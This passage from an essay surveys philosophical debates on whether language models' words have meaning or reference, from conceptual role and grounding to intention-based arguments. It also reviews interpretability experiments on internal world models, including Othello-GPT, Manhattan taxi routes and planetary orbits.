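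Merrill, Linzen and others tried a similar test on real models in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024). The test identified entailment well above chance on many datasets, but entailed sentences were more likely to follow, whereas the theory predicted they would be less likely. Real writers repeat themselves and spell out conclusions. Next-word probabilities therefore carry information about entailment, which is a relation of meaning, although not for the reason given in the proof.

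### Meaning as a place in a network

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that the critics are wrong to treat reference as the basis of meaning. Many terms, including their examples "perpetual motion machine" and "justice", have a meaning without referring to anything in the world. On their view, such a term gets its meaning from its conceptual role, which is its place in a network of inferences with other concepts. People use that network whenever they write, so text contains plenty of evidence about it, and a model can learn the roles without seeing or touching anything.

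The examples are less helpful than they seem. Perpetual motion machines don't exist, but machines and motion do, so someone could reasonably say that the phrase gets its meaning from words that do refer. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the related argument that many different networks could be internally consistent, as a careful fantasy novel is, so something has to pick out the one that fits our world. It may well be picked out by the fact that people who live in this world wrote the text, but then meaning depends partly on where the text came from, and conceptual role alone doesn't explain it.

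Millière and Buckner list further difficulties. If a word's meaning depends on the entire network, then any change of belief threatens to change the meaning of every word. It is also hard to see how relations among symbols could determine what would make a sentence true. Ned Block, who developed a version of the theory in 1986, wasn't sure whether conceptual role is meaning or only helps to determine it. His version also required the network to connect a creature's sensory input to its actions, and a text-only model doesn't perceive or act in any ordinary sense.

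It is also unclear whether next-token prediction teaches inferential roles. "Salt" and "pepper" often appear together, but the presence of salt implies nothing about pepper. Evidence like Merrill's on entailment helps address this doubt because it concerns what follows from what. It would not satisfy Fenoglio (2026), who treats inference as a social practice in *Asymmetric Communication*. On this view, people who assert something take on a commitment that others can challenge and hold them to. Fenoglio argues that a model does not take on such commitments, however capable it becomes, and acknowledges that no behaviour could meet this requirement, so no benchmark bears on it.

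The theory does look right for some words. "And" and "or" don't name anything, and their meaning seems to be just what one may infer from sentences that contain them. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model could learn such words from text as fully as anyone can.

### Colours and compass points

Another reply is that the structure of language resembles the structure of the world. Red is more like orange than like green, and people may also use "red" and "orange" in more similar ways than "red" and "green". A model that learned enough of these patterns would arrange its colour words much as the colours themselves are arranged.

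Experiments on long-outdated models found such matches, several of which Coelho Mollo and Millière describe. Abdou and colleagues reported in 2021 that models' internal representations of colour terms corresponded to CIELAB, a space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. In 2022 Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour names with their RGB codes, which specify amounts of red, green and blue. GPT-3 then produced good codes for other colour names.

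Web pages list many colour names beside their codes, so GPT-3 may have memorised some of these pairs. Memorisation is harder to use as an explanation for its results on Patel and Pavlick's test of direction words. They made small grids from text characters, with one special character whose position illustrated a word such as "left" or "northeast". After seeing examples of only some of the words, GPT-3 could apply others to new grids, even when the experimenters had rotated the grid world, but smaller models couldn't.

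The match also holds beyond small domains. Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard compared 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images, and found that a linear mapping could translate between the two kinds of internal space. The match improved as the models got larger.

But philosophers have known since the 1920s that if any structure-preserving mapping counts as a match, matches can be found almost anywhere. If you turn a compass card ninety degrees, north is still opposite south and east is still a quarter-turn clockwise from north. All the relations among the words stay the same even though every word now marks the wrong direction, so the relations alone can't determine which way north is.

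In Patel and Pavlick's experiments, the examples in the prompt connected a few words to positions on a grid. GPT-3 could then work out the others, much as a reader who knows "horse" and "stripes" can learn "zebra". These results are good evidence that a model trained on text needs very little outside help to connect a whole family of words to something else. They don't show that it needs none, and the grid was itself made of typed characters.

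### Can post-training tie a model to the world?

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the published version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper, defends the stronger claim that a model's internal states can be about the world even if the model has no senses or body. Its two conditions for this come from theories that philosophers developed mainly for animals. First, the state must carry information about what it represents, as smoke carries information about fire. Second, evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carried that information.

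The second condition allows for error. Smoke without fire isn't an error. But some neurons in the visual cortex fire when an edge is in view, and evolution selected them for detecting edges. If one fires when there is no edge, that is an error, because the neuron has failed to perform its function.

The paper argues that a model can meet the first condition through an indirect link to the things people write about, because those things have influenced the text. Most people's only link to enriched uranium is similarly indirect, through what others have told them. The second condition, that the model's internal states have the function of tracking facts, is harder to meet. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token correctly, which depends only on the text. In post-training, however, human raters rank answers partly by whether they are true, and the truth of an answer such as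 "Canberra is the capital of Australia" depends on facts about Australia. If training keeps certain internal states because they help to produce true answers, then those states have the function of tracking facts, and a false answer can be a real misrepresentation. The model needn't be especially accurate, just as a deer can represent predators even if it often bolts when there are none.

Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, doubts that post-training can matter so much. Schüle thinks that it mostly controls a model's output and leaves the internal representations largely unchanged, and that earlier GPT models handled meaning in much the same way without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that a state's function depends on why training kept it, even if the state hardly changed. This reply works for states that training would have removed had they been less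 useful, but it is doubtful that training selected states it merely left alone.

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) objects that the connection to the world belongs to the raters. The theory became credible as an account of creatures that evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, whereas post-training selects a model for producing adequate language. For example, if every rater believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour "Sydney", so the states that survive may be those that track raters' approval. Still, schoolteachers also reward the answers they believe, sometimes wrongly, and nobody concludes that their pupils' word "Australia" is about the teacher.

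Rewarding reasoning models for success on checkable tasks weakens the objection a little further, because a program that crashes fails its tests whatever anyone thinks of it. But such tasks mostly connect the model to numbers and the behaviour of computers, and it would take a further argument to show that the model's word "uranium" is connected to uranium.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what this kind of grounding is worth if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system can have such grounding without understanding anything or having a mind. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, they also allow that the contents of a model's states may be partly or wholly alien and need not match human concepts. If their argument works, it refutes the claim that nothing inside a language model could be about the world, but it doesn't establish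 that the state active when a model writes "bear" is about bears.

### What images change

Bender and Koller's first premise does not apply to a model trained on images as well as text. One common method trains the model to match pictures with their captions. This teaches it to place matching words and images close together in the same internal space.

This gives the model information that writers leave out. A photograph of a dog shows the shape of its ears even if no one mentions them. Photographs can also supply the kind of fixed points that the compass card lacked. Shifting all the colour words consistently round the colour wheel would leave the pattern of their use in text unchanged, but photographs of grass would show that "green" now went with the wrong pixels.

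Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model trained on images may still represent only patterns in its input, not the things pictured. They use a thought experiment to argue that richer data would not be enough. Millions of people have an implant from birth that records everything they see, hear and do, and a network trains on the recordings by predicting the next few seconds from what came before. The network would link the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick about as closely as a person does. Yet, like a language model, it has only predicted records of other people's lives. If learning from records cuts a language model off from the world, it cuts this network off too. Coelho Mollo and Millière see the difference between the two as one of degree, in how much information about the world their records contain.

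Giving a language model a robot body doesn't automatically help either. If the model turns "fetch the cup" into commands for a separate controller, the controller moves the arm and the model still only produces text. The 2026 post contrasts this with newer "vision-language-action" models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and the π series from the company Physical Intelligence. These train on images, language, and the robot's posture and movements together, and training preserves some of their internal states because those states help the robot choose actions that succeed. If the robot misjudges where the cup is, it will fail to grasp it, whatever a rater believes about the cup. Cojocariu's objection is therefore much weaker against such a system than against a chatbot.

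None of this affects Bender and Koller's second premise, because they define meaning by what speakers intend to communicate. A picture of an apple shows what apples look like, but not what someone who says "apple" wants.

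## The argument that a model's words refer to nothing because it intends nothing

Bender and Koller define meaning in terms of communicative intentions, so anyone who prefers another definition can ignore their conclusion. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue for the connection instead of stipulating it:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions and beliefs.
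2. Language models have no intentions or beliefs of the right kind.
3. Therefore the words that language models produce have no literal meaning.

If they are right, a model that writes "Paris is in France" hasn't told you anything true, or anything false.

### Which bat?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider a case in which Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, so they take her to mean that, and on their interpretation her sentence is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, because she was talking about an animal. If so, her intention helps determine what "bat" meant, even when everyone else finds another interpretation more natural.

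Many other expressions leave part of their interpretation for the speaker to settle. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either. If Malik is five and measures 130 centimetres, "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds and false if the speaker is comparing him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that when a model writes such a sentence and intends none of the possible readings, nothing makes any of them the right one.

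These cases show at most that intentions are needed to choose among meanings that a sentence already has. To cover every sentence, the two philosophers add that a string of letters means nothing in itself and gets its meaning from conventions, which differ. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in Britain and is about footwear in Canada, so a speaker has to intend to use one set of conventions. They hold that this intention is necessary, though it isn't sufficient, since Sita can't talk about a car by saying "boot" to Canadians who have no way of guessing what she means.

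They don't require the attitudes to be conscious, or the speaker to be able to put them into words, because children mean things by what they say without having any concept of a convention. On this account, Sita intends to say that an animal is in the window if her thought about the animal explains why she produced the sentence.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue, for several reasons, that a model can't meet even this standard. Tokens often don't match units of meaning, and "bat" gets the same code whichever sense the writer meant. The same kind of network can learn from brain scans or protein data, so nothing in its numbers marks them as language. Training rewards a model for predicting tokens, so any implicit beliefs it had would be about tokens. Finally, when Sita tells someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers which subway line goes there, while a model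 computes probabilities for the next token and picks a token partly at random.

The point about "bat" describes only the first step of the computation. Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that a token's initial vector, or list of numbers, carries no information about the surrounding words, but that each layer then updates it using the earlier tokens. The vector for "bat" can therefore differ between a passage about caves and one about baseball. The point about training repeats the redescription fallacy. The comparison with Sita describes her by her thoughts but the model by its arithmetic, and as the blogger anotherpanacea notes in *Denotation Without Answerability*, a description of neurons firing wouldn't mention intentions either, yet people have them. These replies don't show that models have intentions, only that Hattiangadi and Schoubye haven't shown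 that models lack them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn things from chatbots. Suppose an ant crawling in the sand happens to leave a trail in the shape of "A bat is stuck in the window". A passer-by will take "bat" to mean either the animal or the sports equipment, in effect pretending that an English speaker wrote the sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what the reader supplies "ersatz" meaning. Likewise, if you ask a model whether any mammals can fly and it replies that a bat can, you assume it means the animal, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and false. The pretence is worthwhile because it often gives you true beliefs. But nobody would learn much by pretending that ants write English, so there must be some relevant difference between the trail and the model's answer, and an obvious one is that the model learned from text whose writers did mean something.

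### Words with a history

Many philosophers used to think that a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam persuaded many of them otherwise in the 1970s. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt one of their arguments. In the example, Luke, who is taking a logic class, has read only one sentence about Peano, according to which he proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Gödel proved it, so the only substantial thing Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel. Yet when Luke repeats the sentence, he is saying something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel.

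According to Kripke, a causal chain connects a name to the person it refers to. Richard Feynman's parents name him, their friends pick up the name, and it passes from person to person until someone hears it in the marketplace. That person can refer to Feynman even if they can't tell him apart from another physicist, Murray Gell-Mann.

Putnam made a similar case for words that name kinds of things. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches says something false if they point at an elm and say "This is a beech", because ordinary speakers use "beech" for whatever the experts call beeches. Putnam also imagined a Twin Earth, where the stuff in the lakes looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but they would have been talking about different liquids.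 Philosophers call this view externalism, because it makes reference depend partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

Externalism undermines the claim that a model receives only form. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that the strings in its training data have histories, and that the history of "Peano" leads back to Peano. The model has no access to that history, but neither does Luke. They argue that reference depends on whether the model belongs to the community that passes the name on. They take its fairly normal conversation as evidence that it does, but don't claim to settle the question.

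To show that reference requires little contact with the world, they imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only link to the outside is a screen that shows him text and sends messages from his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write messages like "Get me out of here!" Most people would agree that Izzy can refer to Peano. But because Izzy is human, we naturally assume that he wants to get out. So although the example is good evidence that isolation doesn't prevent reference, it isn't evidence that one can refer without intentions.

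### Does the chain need an intention?

Kripke requires that someone who learns a name through the chain intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. If he hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark, he isn't referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention can't be very specific, since Luke means to talk about whoever proved the theorem but still refers to Peano. It may be only an implicit intention to follow the community's usage. They leave open whether a model can have such an intention.

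Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no mental states and argues that the names they use refer anyway. He separates learning a name from using it later. People rarely form an intention about the name each time they say "Obama", so later uses require only that the speaker doesn't intend to use the name differently. Learning a name requires something that ensures continuity with earlier uses. In people this is an intention, and in a model, according to Koch, it is the design, because developers build models to keep using words as the training text uses them. Kripke needed a condition to exclude cases such as a person deciding to call an aardvark Napoleon, but Koch thinks a model can't depart from the practice in this way.

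That last claim is too strong, because a user can tell an assistant that "Napoleon" is now the name of an aardvark, and it will use the name accordingly for the rest of the conversation. Koch could say that the model has joined a new chain, which the user started. This is plausible, but then continuity with the training text isn't guaranteed by design, and something in the conversation has to determine which chain the model is continuing.

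Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, doubts that the absence of a contrary intention is enough for words to refer, even when a person says them. If a woman who had been talking about Obama told us that she hadn't intended to refer to anyone, we would begin to doubt that she had referred to him. Green prefers to distinguish what speakers mean from what their words mean. He can say "Mbwa anabweka", which is Swahili for "The dog barks", without knowing what it means. As long as he is following the grammar and not just making noises, the words keep their usual meaning. A model follows grammar too, so the lack of a communicative intention doesn't prove that its words are meaningless.

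Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that using an English word also requires an intention. Someone whose cough sounds like "go" hasn't used the English word, because they didn't intend to produce a word of English. But the cough resembles the word by accident, while a model produces "go" because of how people have used it. If design can replace the intention to preserve a name's reference, as Koch believes, it is hard to see why it couldn't also replace the intention to use English.

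Jessica Pepp drops the requirement of intention altogether in *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025). Millière and Buckner report that she appeals to cases of involuntary reference and to what young children can do with words, and concludes that a name can keep its reference through mechanical repetition. In the summary of her talk *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp distinguishes between the meaning words get from the beliefs and intentions of the person producing them and the meaning they get from the language itself. She says human speech has both kinds, while a model's text has only the second, which is still real meaning. Millière and Buckner also describe a similar proposal by Emma Borg, who argues that a model's words have the standard content of words of their type because the model defers to the linguistic community, even though it lacks the "original intentionality"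 needed for agency or conscious understanding.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that Pepp and Borg explain how "bat" gets its two dictionary meanings, but not which one it has in a given answer. The difficulty is greater with names. In 2021 Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed that a name used by a system refers to the main causal source of the information the system received under that name in training. Millions of people are called Muhammad. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that if a famous boxer were the main source for that name, a model would be referring to the boxer even when it told another Muhammad his credit score.

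That is a good objection to relying on training data alone, but in practice the model would have got the name from this customer's file or message, and the chain from there leads to the customer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that a speaker can borrow a meaning. If Sita overhears "A bat is stuck in the window" and passes it on without knowing which kind of bat it was, her report means whatever the original speaker meant. They would add that borrowing requires an implicit intention, which Pepp denies. In some cases neither the conversation nor the training text would settle which of two established meanings is right, but that would make the sentence ambiguous rather than meaningless.

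### Libraries and photocopiers

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written without having ideas of their own. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view "bibliotechnism" and ask how it could account for the meaning of a model's text.

A copied word can refer to something even if nobody meant to copy it. If a page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier that starts up by accident, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, because its reference derives from the biographer's. A model, however, also writes sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald explain how these could have meaning by considering simpler programs. One picks single words at random from human text. Each word it copies keeps its meaning,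 but if the program ever produced "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence would be a fluke, like sand blown by the wind into the shape of a sentence. Another program takes a human sentence and replaces the names in it with other names. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false and perhaps entirely new, but clearly means something, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

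Grammatical structure isn't enough to make a sentence intelligible, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a model also preserves the intelligibility of its training text. Their rough test is whether the output would change if that text did. Models trained on intelligible text overwhelmingly produce intelligible text, and models trained on gibberish would very probably produce gibberish. So a new sentence can inherit the meanings of its words from earlier uses and its intelligibility from the training text.

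Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a model is sensitive only to statistical patterns that happen to accompany intelligibility. Suppose people spoke a language with the same sentences in the same proportions as English, but with very different meanings. A model trained on their text would end up with the same weights and produce the same strings as one trained on English. This is true, but a photocopier would also produce the same marks from a page in either language, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning. If meaning is inherited, identical strings should mean different things when they come from different communities, just as "water" means different things on Earth and Twin Earth.

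Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues against inherited meaning with a different example of a copier. A man who can't read Egyptian hieroglyphs carefully copies some out. He is conscious and acts intentionally, but the signs mean nothing to him, and Krzanowski concludes that their meaning belongs to the people who can read them. The example convincingly shows that the man doesn't understand the signs, but it doesn't show that the copy is meaningless. An Egyptologist who translated it would be discovering its meaning, not inventing one.

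### Naming something new

Inheritance works less well for a name that nobody has used before. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, a long-superseded model, to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts under the new name so that they could guess who it was. It described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. This is plausibly Robespierre, but presumably no one had called him "Marion Starlight" before, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text.

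In a second task, a model would draw a new picture out of typed characters, name its parts and describe it using those names. Even the things named would be new. Lederman and Mahowald assumed that models could do this but didn't test it systematically.

They consider whether the reference could come from some other person's intentions:

| Whose intentions? | Lederman and Mahowald's objection |
|---|---|
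| The raters in post-training | A base model could probably do the task well enough for its names to have an equal claim to refer |
| The developers | If one team built a model to measure the probability of sentences and another built the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred |
| The user | The name would still seem to refer if a random process had happened to generate the prompt |
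| The reader | A reader could make equally good sense of words that the wind had written in the sand |

The objection about developers also applies to Wheeler (2025), who argues in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* that a model's names don't belong to any human chain and get their reference from its designers' intentions. The objection about users is weaker. A random process would almost never produce that prompt, and in the actual case a user wanted the invented name to stand for whomever the model went on to describe. An intention can be general and still give a name its reference. Similarly, a precise thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has thought about, because its makers intended every reading to count as a temperature.

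Lederman and Mahowald think it is simpler to suppose that the model itself intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. They rely on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour accurately across many situations and more simply than the alternatives do. Gravity explains a falling apple better than a desire to reach the ground would, because it is just as simple and predicts more. But wanting a coffee explains why someone bought one far more simply than a description of their cells would.

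On this view, experiments can partly settle whether a model has intentions. If it meant Robespierre from the start, its answers to further questions about Marion Starlight should fit him, and it should name him each time we rerun the end of the conversation. A model that named Robespierre in one run and his ally Saint-Just in the next would have been giving answers that fit a description without having chosen anyone. Millière and Buckner report a less demanding explanation from Pepp, who thinks a model might have a thing "in mind" in some primitive way that doesn't require full beliefs or intentions.

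### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Cappelen and Dever went further in 2025 and argued that language models have the whole range of mental states. As Millière and Buckner describe the argument, we say that a chatbot answered a question, we mean it literally, and our judgements about such things are generally reliable. Only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question, so a reason to think that a model answers questions is also a reason to think that it has beliefs and intentions.

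Cappelen and Dever's argument won't persuade anyone who accepts Hattiangadi and Schoubye's, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model says anything, and so would deny that it answers questions. They can explain our talk of models answering questions as part of the same pretence that supplies ersatz meaning. Cappelen and Dever are right that one can't accept the answers as genuine and reject everything that answering involves, but one can instead reject what answering involves and conclude that the answers aren't genuine.

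Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models satisfy existing theories of belief and desire. They conclude that models have robust internal representations of the world, which carry information, affect what the models write, and arose through a selective process of training. Belief and desire also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for these inconclusive. Models' behaviour in games suggests that they form plans, but Goldstein and Levinstein are not sure that what models write is stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of it. It is hard to credit a model with a settled belief if it gives incompatible answers when a question is reworded.

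Other researchers doubt that anyone can yet detect a model's beliefs, even if it has them. Millière and Buckner describe experiments by Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, published in 2024 on models that are now out of date. The experiments examined probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a feature out of a network's internal activity. The probes had learned to tell true statements from false ones, but they did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. They had probably learned to recognise something that often goes with truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia. This is a reason to distrust the probes, but it isn't evidence that the models had no beliefs.

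Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street raise a similar problem about degrees of belief. If you ask a model how confident it is, the answer depends partly on random sampling, and the probability it gives to a string of tokens isn't its confidence in the claim that the string expresses.

Desires may be harder to establish than beliefs. Patrick Butlin argues that a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs that help it reach a goal over several steps, and Millière and Buckner think many systems built on language models arguably qualify. Butlin requires more for desires, including a coherent set of goals acquired through learning, but designers usually specify the goals of these systems.

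But Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument doesn't depend on whether models have desires in this demanding sense. By their own account, an implicit intention to say something is a connection between an internal representation of it and the words that come out. If Goldstein and Levinstein are right that models represent the world and that these representations help produce their text, then models already have much of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye say they lack. Whether their second premise is true therefore depends on what happens inside the network, which we can't infer from the fact that it processes tokens.

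## Whether models build internal models of the things they write about

Anyone with access to a network's weights can record every number it computes, but it is harder to decide which of those numbers, if any, represent something outside the network, such as a bat or a bridge.

### What it takes to represent something

Philosophers commonly set three conditions for a state of a system to represent something. The state must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and the state must be capable of being wrong. Tree rings meet only the first condition. They are wide after wet years and narrow after dry ones, but the tree does not use this information, and a ring that does not match the year's rainfall is not an error.

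Beckmann and Queloz accept that any system that predicts complex data well will have internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the data. They discuss a sceptic's example of a climate model that has no variable for jet streams. A suitable classifier could still find the jet streams in its numbers, but nobody would say that the model understands them.

Probes test the first condition. Researchers run a network on many inputs, record its activity at one layer, and label each input according to whether some feature is present. They then train the probe to predict the labels from the activity and test it on new inputs. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

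score = w · x + b

where x is the list of activity values, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A positive score means that the feature is present. A more complex probe can find information in a more tangled form, but its success proves less, because the probe may be doing some of the work itself. One check is to train the same probe on a network with random weights.

Researchers test the second condition with activation edits. They change the network's internal activity, typically until the probe gives a different reading, and let the network finish its computation. If the output changes to fit the new reading, the network was using the information. If the output doesn't change, the probe may have found information that is present in the network but that the network doesn't use.

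Neither probing nor editing settles whether a state can be wrong. Suppose a probe reads "white disc" when the disc on a square is black. The network may be wrong about the disc, or its state may stand for something slightly different, such as whether a certain move is legal, and be right about that. The probe can't distinguish these cases, because the researchers chose its labels. Editing the state shows what it leads to, but not what it is supposed to track. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, what it is supposed to track depends on why training kept the state. Beckmann and Queloz mention a weaker requirement that language models easily meet, which is that people can judge the system's use of a concept to be correct or incorrect.

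### Learning Othello from lists of moves

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network on the board game Othello (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

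The network, Othello-GPT, learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3, D3, C5, with each square represented by one of 60 arbitrary tokens. The input did not describe the board, the two colours, or which squares were adjacent, such as C4 and B4. After training, the network's first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

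They then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes with one extra layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong about a quarter of the time, so most of the information must have come from training.

The researchers picked a disc, say a white one on E6, and adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe classified it as black. They repeated this at each later layer, because the network otherwise partly reversed the change. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing moves and illegal ones. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activity alone. The edits also reduced the average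 from 2.59 errors to 0.06 on a separate set of 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, which the network therefore can't have learned from its training games.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model represented the board more simply than it had seemed. They trained linear probes to classify discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. These labels suit the task because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players. The researchers could now flip a disc in the model's representation just by adding a fixed direction to the network's activity, which left an average of 0.10 errors. They could also erase a disc, which left an average of 0.02.

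Beckmann and Queloz think these results answer the sceptic who raised the climate model. The network stores the board in a simple form, and its moves depend on that stored board. They also found that the probes' directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, roughly reproducing the grid. This is weaker evidence, because they didn't test whether the network uses the arrangement, and Li and colleagues had seen a fainter version of it in an untrained network.

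*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* reports that versions of the Othello network with few layers represent the board but fail to use that representation in choosing moves. The finding that networks learn to represent the board doesn't depend on one design, however. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

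Othello-GPT therefore meets the first two conditions, but the evidence that it meets the third is weaker. The network outputs moves that are illegal in the real game, as if it were mistaken about the board, after experimenters flip a disc in its internal board and so cause the mistake themselves. The network's own rare illegal moves would be better evidence. If the probe showed a wrong board each time, and the move would have been legal on that board, it would be natural to say that the network had misrepresented the position.

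### Many small rules

A person following a game from a list of moves would update the board after each one. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT can't do this, because it has eight layers and would need one for each move, up to 60.

Instead, the network seems to rely on many narrow rules. Beckmann and Queloz describe work from 2024 that found several kinds. One rule updates a few squares when someone has just played A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. It applies only to that part of the board, so the network needs other rules elsewhere. Some neurons detect patterns that make a particular move legal. Others, called "clock neurons", respond to how far the game has gone and favour moves that are common at that stage, such as moves to the edge late in the game.

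Nanda and colleagues found another sign that the network uses more than one procedure. From about the middle of the game, it often finds the right set of moves before the layer where the complete board first appears. One possible reason is that most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a shortcut works well. Yet flipping a disc still changed the predictions correctly in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors. The network apparently uses both the board and the shortcuts.

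These findings don't rule out a compact algorithm that nobody has found. But they show why saying that a language model "has a world model" can be misleading. Othello-GPT has an accurate record of the current board position, which is different from having a general model of the rules that change it.

### The map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a larger setting than Othello's 64-square board. They represented the streets of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Using records of taxi rides, they produced sequences that each gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained three transformers on these sequences without showing them a map. One was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes after the street lengths were randomly altered to imitate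 traffic, and the third on 91 million random walks.

All three models did very well on the usual tests. Nearly all the turns they gave were legal, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection from their activations more than 90% of the time. The first model found the shortest route between new pairs of places in 97% of cases.

However, legal next steps are poor evidence of a map, as Vafa and colleagues show with a variant of Connect 4. Players drop discs into seven columns, each of which holds 1,000, until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

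They therefore tested whether the models treated two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead, as leading to the same place. If so, the models should allow the same continuations after both. The model trained on shortest routes passed 10% of the time, the one trained on altered shortest routes 5%, and the one trained on random walks 50%. This is a strict standard, because a single continuation allowed after the first route but not the second counts as a failure.

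Their other results don't depend on this standard. They drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model, adding a false street only when a route wouldn't otherwise fit. The map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. For comparison, they took correct routes and changed directions at random, at the model's error rate. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors don't explain the flaws in the model's map.

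They also forced the models to take detours by sometimes replacing a direction with another legal one. When this happened at 1% of steps, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half the steps were detours.

The training data clearly made a large difference. A model trained only on efficient journeys gets little training in what to do after a wrong turn. Similarly, in Othello, a network trained on random games passed the stricter tests, while one trained on championship games failed. The results are therefore poor evidence that predicting the next token can't produce a world model. They are better evidence that a successful probe can mislead, since a probe of the random-walk model found the current intersection 99% of the time even though the model's routes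 didn't fit together into a possible city.

### Orbits without gravity

A model may also keep track of where things are without having learned the law that moves them. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets by treating their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton's later theory also gave the force between a planet and the sun:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained on orbits would learn Newton's law of gravitation. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly.

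They then trained it a little further to predict forces, assuming that a network that had learned Newton's mechanics would need only a few examples. Given the true force for 1% of the positions in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They next gave it more examples from thousands of other systems and used software to find the formula that best fit its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. When they gave a simple comparison program the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times.

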